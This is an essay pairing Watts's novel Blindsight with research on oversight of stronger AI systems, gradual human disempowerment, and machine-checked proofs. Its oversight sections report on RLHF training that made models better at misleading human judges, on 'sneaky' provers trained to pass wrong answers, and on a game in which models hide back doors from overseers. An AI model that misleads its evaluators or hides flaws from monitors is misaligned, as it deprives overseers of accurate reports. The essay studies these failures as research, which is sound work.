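A figurehead has the title while someone else makes the decisions. If the secret command reading is right, the crew are trying to influence a figurehead when they try to influence Sarasti. After Szpindel's death, Bates warns that the crew can't safely continue without knowing more about Rorschach's traps. Sarasti surprises her by agreeing, and then bursts the tent over the entrance they had cut, letting Rorschach's atmosphere pour out so that he can see how it reacts. Until the last few minutes she hopes he will change his mind, but he may only have been following instructions.

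The crew's safeguards fail in the same way. Szpindel's rule for monitoring Sarasti is to start worrying if they ever stop seeing him altogether, but they keep seeing him and learn nothing about the Captain. Withholding the antiEuclideans could disable Sarasti, who is a vampire, but it wouldn't affect the Captain, which is a computer. Even the mutiny Siri expected would have removed only the Captain's mouthpiece. After Sarasti dies, the ship keeps giving instructions through his body.

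People have had similar trouble with human intermediaries. In October 1919 a stroke partly paralysed the American president Woodrow Wilson, and for months his wife, Edith, controlled which papers and visitors reached him. She later wrote in her memoirs that she had never made a single decision about public affairs, and had decided only what was important and when to bring it to her husband. In a president's office, those are major decisions. That December two senators visited his bedroom to find out whether he was fit to govern. They found him able to talk, which calmed the rumours, but they couldn't tell from the visit who had been making decisions since October.

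Wilson's cabinet knew that somebody stood between them and the president, so they could argue about whether this was acceptable. A crew can't have that argument if it doesn't know its commander is a figurehead. The Captain's excuse, that people are happier this way, might persuade someone who had agreed to the arrangement, but nobody asked the crew to agree to it.

### The argument of November 2026

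In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to machines. According to the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their reasoning resembles Szpindel's. They think that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people ought to use once statistics show that the cars are safer.

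A spokesperson for Anthropic told Axios that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. But Mills also collected remarks in which Amodei favoured giving up some of that control. In a February interview, Amodei said that people would want AI to take over where lives or safety were at stake, though society would need time to adapt. He also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. He added that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

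Rival executives disagreed without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. The Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though only some of them welcomed it.

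Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, he wrote, and society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question to the old argument over autocracy, saying autocracy would be wrong even if an autocrat made decisions faster. Castro explains that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that his post didn't address his earlier remarks.

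He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is reasonable, and most of his earlier remarks fit it. Someone can let a machine drive without letting it choose the destination. On *Theseus*, however, the two overlap. The crew are happy to let the ship handle tasks such as dodging a rock, building a probe or plotting an orbit. By the time they wake, such tasks have taken them half a light year from home, to a place none of them chose.

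The comparison with self-driving cars supports less than the employees want it to. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. The arithmetic is the same as for Sarasti's 59 correct calls. A company with enough cars can drive that many miles, but nobody can collect similar evidence about governing, because a society makes few decisions of the same kind and people disagree afterwards about which ones went well.

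Altman and Wang's position has a different weakness. A promise to keep humans in charge depends on those humans having the power to refuse, and *Theseus* would have passed a simple inspection because an officer with a name and a title gave every order. Amodei's complaint about slogans is partly fair here, but it also applies to his own company. He wants people to keep supervising AI that helps build the next generation of AI, because its abilities could otherwise grow faster than anyone can control. The Straits Times reports that Claude was already writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September.

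## The people on Earth who are no longer needed

Mission Control supervises *Theseus* on behalf of everyone on Earth, but by 2082 machines do most of the work people used to do. The novel shows this society mainly through a few people in Siri's life.

Chelsea was a brain editor until her work was automated. She hasn't given up on the world, and she distrusts virtual company. She tells Siri that a simulated family may look, feel and smell right, but it's "just shadows on the cave wall". Other children beat Siri's friend Pag when he was a boy because his religious parents wouldn't have his genes improved. As an adult, he has had to have himself enhanced to keep his profession. Siri still has work too, although he has conceded to Bates that software could do much of it.

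Siri's mother, Helen, leaves the physical world for Heaven two months before the alien probes arrive. Its residents live in virtual worlds of their own design and can choose how fast time seems to pass, while their bodies lie in storage with hoods over their eyes and ears. When Siri visits with his father, Jim, she meets them in an empty beige sphere and looks twenty years younger than her real body. She says she wishes Jim would join her, and he answers that "someone has to keep the lights on". Jim does secret government work, and for years Helen complained that he vanished for months and left her to raise a child alone.

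Siri thinks Helen's complaint was a pretext, and that she left because she couldn't bear to look at the boy who had replaced her son after the brain surgery. If he is right, Helen is a poor example of someone automation drove out of the world. Cheap machines allowed her to leave, but she wanted to for an ordinary family reason.

Siri remarks that commercial ships carry deckhands they don't need, so that people who stay outside Heaven can pretend to be useful. *Theseus* carries none, and even its specialists have little to do with running it. Its cockpit has two seats that nobody expects to use. The specialists could close the hatches between compartments if that made them feel safer, but in an emergency the hatches would slam shut before a human could understand the alarm.

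People had also shown little curiosity about what lay beyond their own neighbourhood. Before the probes came, nobody had travelled to the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, and nobody had sent even a robot there for decades. Jim's superiors could have sent one, but everything people needed was closer to home. They found the aliens' radio signal partly by luck, when an old machine studying comets picked up a transmission it couldn't interpret.

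### Three different losses

Calling these people redundant can mean that they have lost paid work, an understanding of how the world is run, or the power to change it. Watts tends to show all three losses together, but history has examples of each happening alone.

Members of the British Parliament drew no salary until 1911, and many lived on rent from land. They had no jobs in the ordinary sense, but they governed an empire. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the directors of several large banks approved holdings of mortgage securities that few of them could have valued. The directors had salaries and the authority to sell, but they didn't understand what their banks owned. In 1901, women from the Lancashire cotton mills took Parliament a petition with nearly 30,000 signatures asking for the vote. They earned wages and knew well what Parliament did, but they couldn't vote for its members.

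Siri is closest to the mill workers. He works for the Kurzweil Institute, whose researchers are trying to solve a problem that has held up AI for decades. The authorities have his contract cancelled to free him for the mission. He asks his father, Jim, what would happen if he refused. Jim doesn't answer, and Siri assumes that someone would adjust his brain chemistry until he agreed. He is one of the few people on Earth whose work the authorities badly want, and this leaves him less free than Chelsea.

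Helen can change almost anything in her virtual surroundings but has no control over the building that houses her body. The staff have assured the family that everything is reversible, but Siri has never met anyone who came back. He has heard rumours that the storage company trims off unneeded body parts to save space. Helen would have no way of noticing, so if the rumours are true, she depends on people like Jim to stop it.

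It matters to distinguish these losses because they have different remedies. A government could replace Chelsea's income with a monthly payment, but that wouldn't help her understand what the machines were doing. A good synthesist might improve her understanding without giving her a vote. And a vote would be of limited use if she had no idea what she was voting on.

### Whether the Singularity has already happened

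"Maybe the Singularity happened years ago," Siri says after describing his profession, and he suspects that people don't want to admit they were left behind. The term, which the novelist Vernor Vinge popularised in a 1993 essay, usually means the point at which machines more intelligent than people take over technological progress, after which people can no longer predict its course.

Siri has also described the Singularity as still to come. The Kurzweil Institute's researchers promised that, once they had solved their problem, they would be eighteen months from copying a personality into a computer and two years from reliably imitating human consciousness in software. That was supposed to bring on a Singularity almost fifty years overdue. Both statements can be true if they refer to different events. The institute was waiting for a particular machine, while Siri is asking whether people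 have already lost track of what their machines are doing.

He has a good case that people no longer understand their machines. They can't follow their own computers' output, and even Siri, who can recite how the ship's engine works, says it is magic to him.

The case that people have also lost power is weaker. Within two months of the probes' arrival, somebody redirected the economy to defence. Commercial ships got weapons, orbital habitats got new protection, and long-running research lost its funding, at a cost that pushed even a "post-scarcity economy" towards bankruptcy. A society that had handed everything to its machines might not have been able to change direction so abruptly, but the machines may have recommended the change. Officials could have been following advice they didn't understand, as the crew follow Sarasti, and the public couldn't have told the difference. Siri doesn't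 mention any case in which officials overruled the machines, which would be evidence against his suspicion.

People might fail to notice such an event because it needn't happen all at once. Machines can overtake people in one occupation after another. Chelsea knows roughly when they overtook people in brain editing, but she has no reason to know when they did so in economic planning, and the planners have little reason to tell her.

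Siri begins his story by saying that his profession spared him the worse fate befalling Earth, then adds that this fate may have been a better one. On the way home, he concludes from the little he hears in the shuttle that the vampires are killing the people who revived them. He thinks people brought this on themselves, and that he may be the last conscious being anywhere by the time he arrives. He could easily be wrong, since he wakes for only an hour at a time and is afraid to radio and ask.

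If he is right, the end comes from the vampires. People gave them important work and relied on a drug to keep them dependent. The residents of Heaven would be least able to resist, because they can't even stand up unless somebody lets them out.

### Losing control without a takeover

The vampire revolt in *Blindsight* is sudden. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies gradually, without a revolt and without any machine planning it.

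They begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy, but also just by being necessary. A customer can buy coffee because some employer needs her work and pays her for it. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Governments have needed people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave even dictators a reason to educate them.

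AI could remove that necessity. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. A machine that can do nearly any mental work leaves them nowhere to move. Firms that keep people on, or insist that people review every decision, lose business to firms that don't. As wages shrink, workers' spending has less influence on what the economy produces. Deliberate influence weakens too, since a strike doesn't threaten an employer who no longer needs the strikers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think.

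Systems that already reward harmful behaviour would produce more of it. A media company that profits from compulsive viewing, for example, could test thousands of variations of its content to find the most compulsive. In the past this damage had a limit, because an ideology or business that ruined its followers eventually ran out of them. Machines that produce and spread ideas among themselves wouldn't face that limit.

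Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one system can be relied on to protect people in another, for instance through laws that preserve jobs. They argue that companies that gain from automation will spend part of the gain on lobbying and shaping public opinion, get friendlier laws, and grow richer still. As these pressures reinforce each other, people end up unable to direct resources or influence decisions, perhaps permanently. In the worst case they can't secure food and shelter.

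The paper separates relative from absolute disempowerment, and an invented example shows why relative disempowerment is hard to notice. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and human spending directs all of it. It grows to 1,000 units, while the human share falls to a fifth. People now have 200 units and are twice as rich, but something else directs the other 800. If competition from AI companies then makes land, energy and food five times as expensive, those 200 units buy only two-fifths of the necessities that 100 used to buy. People would have had a prosperous decade before the shortage. Wages may not reveal the problem early either. In a simple model in the paper, they rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete.

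Heaven fits this description closely. Kulveit and colleagues think virtual worlds full of artificial companions could be cheap in such an economy even as necessities grew scarce. Helen can have any landscape she likes, but storage space for her body is scarce.

The most doubtful step in the argument is that people who are no longer needed will be ignored. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid of them. States that live on oil are a better test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many people. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. Norway, the exception usually cited, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. But there has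 not yet been a democracy whose government needed hardly any of its citizens. Norway still depends on its workers for most of what it does, and its pensioners have children who pay taxes.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the broader objection that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They depict a society sliding into catastrophe with no serious opposition, though people have usually reacted to new technology by organising, quarrelling, and sometimes reversing course. Their reaction also depends on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and a society that expects machines to replace it could change abruptly before any machine replaces it. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity" and argues that the most consequential disruptions may come from the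 expectation of advanced AI as well as from AI itself.

This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but it does less to show that people would be safe. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and they reply that resistance gets harder as people lose the money and the indispensable jobs that made it effective. Jedlička would need to show that the opposition comes early enough, and social conflict doesn't reliably end with ordinary people in charge. If both are partly right, the best time to resist is while employers and governments still need the people who object.

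The novel has more conflict than *Gradual Disempowerment*. Armed sentries at the exit from Heaven watch for Realists, the insurgents whom Bates once fought. The Realists don't win, or even slow the change much, but Watts expected some people to object violently to a comfortable life in storage.

### What mathematicians expect

These effects may show up early in mathematics, since AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 people at nearly sixty institutions between 17 September and 8 October. About 85 percent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. In the survey, 69.9 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone down over the previous couple of months.

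The result is striking but easy to read too much into. The organisers, all at MIT, sent the form through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and they say it isn't a rigorous study. Worried people may have been more likely to answer. If only half of young mathematicians felt their chances had fallen, but those people were 2.3 times as likely to fill in the form, the result would still be about 70 percent. The answers also record only the direction of change, so someone whose chance fell from 90 percent to 85 counts the same as someone who is giving up. On the other hand, almost everyone replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems, and a later survey might well have found more pessimism.

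DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that more than three quarters of respondents also said AI had made them less keen to do research, and that over half of those who used it in their research didn't enjoy doing so. About 17 percent were nevertheless paying $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3 percent expected more difficulty getting an academic post. One respondent worried that an administrator would choose $2,000 worth of AI use over a $40,000 postdoc. Another had published papers that were mostly write-ups of proofs an AI had found, and thought the results were nice but wasn't proud of them.

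These people still have their positions, so the survey records their expectations. Kulveit and colleagues predict this and call it "anticipatory disinvestment". People stop learning a skill because they expect machines to take it over, and the shortage of skilled people then makes the machines more necessary. This also resembles Jedlička's run on the bank. But the survey is a small example of the resistance that Jedlička says the scenarios leave out. It grew from a questionnaire that the same three researchers used to write an open letter to their department. They end by urging journal editors, hiring committees and leading mathematicians to take young researchers' worries into account.

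"Math used to have 2 sides, solving and explaining," one respondent wrote, and thought the human part was shrinking to explaining. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) hope to make a profession of explaining. They argue that AI will push mathematicians towards understanding, judgement and communication rather than make them obsolete, and that departments should hire people for their talks and discussion as well as their papers. This would preserve human understanding of mathematics even if machines did most of the proving. But a university that hired mathematicians mainly for their theorems may not see why it should pay for this. In that case people would lose the understanding because they had lost the work, even if no machine hid anything from them.

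### Who still has to be there

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much they still need their own staff. The best known come from Google DeepMind, where AI wrote 91.3 percent of code changes as of September, but about 88 percent of changes still needed a human. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) explains that the company counted a change as fully autonomous if people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. Only 11.9 percent of changes qualified, and the company counted the remaining 88.1 percent as needing a human.

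So the figure covers very different amounts of human work. An engineer counts as needed whether they rewrote the core of a program or typed three short corrections, but a change that somebody requested and then corrected once still counts as autonomous.

It also doesn't show how many engineers the company needs. Suppose a team used to make 1,000 changes a month at ten hours of human work each, or 10,000 hours. If 880 of those changes now take one hour of human work each and the others take none, the team needs 880 hours, less than 9 percent of the original total, even though a human is still involved in 88 percent of the changes. The company could keep everyone busy by making more than eleven times as many changes, and it may want to, but that depends on how much software it can use.

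The figure is better evidence that AI isn't yet improving itself without people. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training method as good as one human researchers had just published. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of that method's gains. People still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

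Some evidence points the other way, including some from the same company. On 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, not that the scientists had become unnecessary. But his statement is hard to reconcile with no significant acceleration a month earlier.

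The independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the same findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On the whole, then, the engineers at these companies are still needed as the work speeds up, though no one knows how long that will last.

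Watts has written about AI since *Blindsight*, though not always about redundancy. His essay for *The Atlantic*, *Conscious AI Is the Second-Scariest Kind* (2024), is about whether machines might become conscious. His short novel *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* (2018) is closer to the subject, but in it people are still needed. An AI called the Chimp runs a ship that builds gateways across the galaxy for millions of years. The Chimp's designers kept it simple so that it would never develop aims of its own, and it has to wake a few of the crew whenever it meets a problem it can't solve. The crew are cleverer than the Chimp, but it decides who wakes and when, so they have to plan their mutiny a few days at a time, with thousands of years in between.

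## Checking answers that one could not have produced

For a large class of questions, people can verify answers they could not have produced, because an answer can be much easier to check than to find. Siri Keeton denies this when he defends his profession by claiming that people can neither understand a greater mind's analysis nor verify its answers, though he is often right that they can't understand the analysis.

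### Finding and checking

Someone who factors 8,051 by trying each prime in turn reaches 83 on the twenty-third attempt, while checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. The gap widens as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two twenty-digit primes by the school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Recovering them from the product by trial division could require trying about two billion billion primes. Mathematicians know far better methods, but those are still much slower than multiplication.

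Anyone who notices that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100 can factor it quickly, because 90² − 7² equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Another person can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97 without learning about the squares, and the check is just as reliable if the answer came from a vampire or a lucky guess.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives a larger example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose Meta's chief executive asks an employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs. The P versus NP problem, which remains open, is whether every question whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

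The employee might instead report that no such group exists. The boss has no list to check, and nobody knows a short proof of absence that would work for every network. Overseers hear many claims like this, for example that a program contains no back door or that no other plan is safer. The crew could use their mirrors to confirm that Rorschach was there, but not to confirm that every alternative to going straight in was worse.

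So Siri's premise is wrong about some answers and close to right about others. Even when an answer can be checked, the check has to be practical for the person doing it. Researchers have tested whether it is by having weak judges oversee stronger AI systems.

### Weaker judges

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. It is hard to study experimentally, because if nobody can judge the stronger system, nobody can score the results either. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* by using questions that had known answers but were hard for their participants. Some were specialised exam questions, and others were about a long text that participants had little time to read. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it.

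That is encouraging for overseers, but it offers little support for Siri's profession, because the participants questioned the machine themselves. Such experiments may also have been run at a favourable time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reanalysed earlier data that had seemed encouraging and found that people had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In one of its own experiments, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in those answers even when they were wrong.

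Burns and colleagues at OpenAI removed the human judge altogether in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a weak model, at about the level of GPT-2, label thousands of examples, with many mistakes. They then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels to see whether it would copy the mistakes or do better than its teacher. They scored the result by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

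share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 percent right, the student gets 75, and the same student trained on correct answers would get 90, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the researchers changed the training so that it could stick to a confident answer its teacher disagreed with. But it recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical analysis, traces the limits mainly to the weak teacher and the training objective, and warns against training the student for so long that it fits the teacher's errors.

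This result is probably the most favorable to Siri's belief that he can handle material he doesn't understand. The teacher got better work from the student than it could have done itself. But the teacher could not measure whether the student had recovered 80 percent of the gap or 10 percent. The researchers could, because they had the correct answers, which Mission Control does not have.

Overseers usually judge by whether an answer looks right to them, and training a model on that judgement can make its errors harder to catch. Chatbot companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), asked people to judge a model's work before and after such training, with three to ten minutes for each item. Although nobody had asked the model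 to deceive anyone, the training made it more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long passage and 18 on programming problems.

Wen and colleagues then tried a perfect reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. The model became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model had learned to choose the right answer but not to explain it, so its judges often said they were unsure.

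Both results count against the synthesist as the novel describes him. His clients keep him employed because they like his reports, and the first experiment shows what selecting for approval can produce. The second shows that accurate reports may not satisfy clients. Sarasti feared roughly this when he decided that Siri had to persuade people as well as inform them.

### Writing for a weaker reader

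One remedy is to train a model to explain itself to a reader who knows less. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems. A "helpful" prover writes correct solutions, a "sneaky" prover writes wrong ones meant to pass as correct, and a much smaller verifier learns to tell them apart. The provers and verifier train in rounds. As the verifier gets harder to fool, the helpful prover has to set out its reasoning so that even this weak reader can see it is correct.

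The game was meant to fix a problem with training a strong model only to get the right answer. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging that model's solutions as they did judging those of a less heavily trained model. As the game went on, people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only a small model had checked them during training. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it would have from training for correctness alone.

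Of these experiments, this one is most like Siri's job, because it produces an account that a less capable reader can use. The main difference is that the solver writes the account and the reader can test each line, whereas Siri hasn't solved the problems he writes about, and his readers can't test his account.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the game's training went on. This is worrying because a reader who receives a clear, well-organised solution isn't told which prover wrote it. The training needed problems with known answers, so nobody can yet run it on questions that people have been unable to answer.

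Legibility helps only if the visible reasoning produced the answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable, because the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

### Setting experts against each other

Debate is a different way to help a weak judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Suppose an argument has a thousand steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one. A random check would find the error one time in a thousand, but an opponent that has found the error can point the judge to it.

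Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges who followed a debate were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those who saw no debate. The debaters could quote passages, and the system marked whether each quotation was genuine. This check helped the judges a great deal, but few real disputes include one. The simpler methods in *Confirmation bias* had no overall advantage, but in one of its studies, arguments for both answers helped people when the AI was wrong.

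Debate can also fail when both sides are competent. A dishonest debater may build an argument so tangled that the honest one knows the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists recent theoretical research on when debate still works despite such arguments. Its own proposal, which relies less on a judge's ability to follow arguments, combines methods for making AI agents act conservatively with a statistical technique for setting the level of caution. This gives formal guarantees while the agent is in use. An overseer could benefit from this method without understanding the agent at all, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether the agent's goals were worth pursuing.

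Debate would give Mission Control two experts to compare, but *Theseus* carries no second vampire to argue against Sarasti. Siri can usefully report that Bates disagrees with Sarasti, but he can't show which step in Sarasti's reasoning is wrong.

How much weaker can an overseer be? Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by treating oversight as a game between unequal players. They gave the players Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rate playing strength:

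weaker player's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap/400))

With a gap of 400 points, this comes to 1/11, or about 9 percent. Engels and colleagues fitted such scores in four games between language models. In one, the stronger side hides a back door in computer code and the overseer has to find it. The others were a debate, a war game, and the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify secret killers.

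They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which each one supervises a slightly stronger system that, once trusted, supervises the next. Shorter steps make each check more reliable, but every extra step is another chance to trust the wrong system. If each check works 90 percent of the time, for example, five checks in a row will all work only 59 percent of the time. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the chain succeeded in 51.7 percent of cases for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10 percent for the back doors and 9.4 percent for the war game.

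These figures depend on the games and shouldn't be read as the chance that anyone will control a real system. But the gap in ability is the same in both cases, so the difference between 52 percent and 9 percent shows that a weak overseer's success depends heavily on the kind of task. Engels and colleagues do give an intermediary a useful role, but theirs can catch the next system in the chain cheating. Siri, the synthesist, stands between weak and strong minds without that ability.

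### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 mathematicians and computer scientists received a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) that none of them had produced. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the hypothesis in 1999.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains with switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and the rule holds if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches makes every rule hold. Anyone can check a proposed setting by reading through the rules. Finding a setting that works is harder because every added switch doubles the number of combinations. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

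Programs can skip many combinations. Suppose a good shortcut makes the work grow as 2^(0.3n), where n is the number of switches. Adding ten switches then multiplies the work by 8 instead of 1,024. A better shortcut might replace 0.3 with 0.2 or 0.1. ETH was the claim that these improvements have a limit, so that for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps.

On 26 October OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that gets below every such limit. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as a comparatively small factor times

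2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O stands for a constant multiplier. The expression log log n divided by √log n takes the place of c and shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for a large enough puzzle it falls below whatever c a defender of ETH picks. Anthropic published its own refutation shortly afterwards.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant left out, it is about 0.97 for a million switches and still 0.66 for 2^100. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type would start to beat the best older ones on 3-SAT in general at around 2^6000 variables. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he expects the new method never to beat the one that working SAT programs already use.

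The refutation also leaves P versus NP open. It gives no faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A synthesist who left out these limits and reported only that a machine had disproved a basic assumption about hard problems would have been accurate, but might have caused a panic about encryption that the theorem did not justify.

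### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

OpenAI published its proof with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, every step has to follow from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. A small core program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on how long the proof is, who wrote it or whether anybody finds it persuasive, so the kind of fluency that misled Wen's judges has no effect.

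Lean is stricter than human readers. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes formalising a classic argument about randomised algorithms. The argument needs n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input. If k is 2, this is false when n is 2, 3 or 4. For example, 3² × 2^(−3) is 9/8. A person writing on paper would dismiss such short inputs, but Lean requires a separate proof for them. It also requires a long proof that a computer can quickly combine strings of bits, which Fortnow had thought too obvious to mention.

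Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of an earlier OpenAI result about the equations of fluid flow. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that somebody must still check what the formal statement means. Suppose a careless definition of running time counted only the steps in which a program prints something. A proof that 3-SAT needs very few such steps would pass every check in Lean, but it would not show that 3-SAT can be solved quickly.

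The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than OpenAI's paper. Either bound refutes ETH, but a reader has to know what ETH is to see that.

Even so, Lean greatly reduces the work of checking. For another OpenAI release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counted twelve formal statements to read in place of 249 pages. By contrast, after running an internal model on ten research problems in February, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. With Lean, an expert no longer has to follow the proof and only has to understand the question.

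This is a clear counterexample to the second half of Siri's premise. People could verify an answer they hadn't been able to find in 27 years, even before any of them understood why it was true.

### Simplifying what one understands

OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead outside experts in checking and understanding the result. He recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose own hypothesis it refuted. According to 许, OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo said the first version of the proof was completely unreadable. The team wanted to understand the proof as well as know whether ETH was false, so they produced a clearer version before publication and planned a working group to write a fully human-readable one. The plan included an online review meeting by the end of the year and an in-person meeting in 2027.

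By 28 October, two days after the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Computational Complexity credits both with aiming for simplicity instead of the best bound. They could safely give up the best bound because they knew the theorem was meant to refute ETH, which fails if the number in the place of c shrinks to zero at any speed. Siri also has to decide what to leave out of every report, but without knowing what the material is for.

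A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a simpler, 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and try out constructions, and found it invaluable, but that the main ideas are their own. A week before they posted the proof, Siggy (2026), who has a doctorate in physics, had outlined the disproof on a blog in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. So in under four weeks, a series of people had restated the idea until it reached someone outside the field. Each of them could check their own version against a fuller one.

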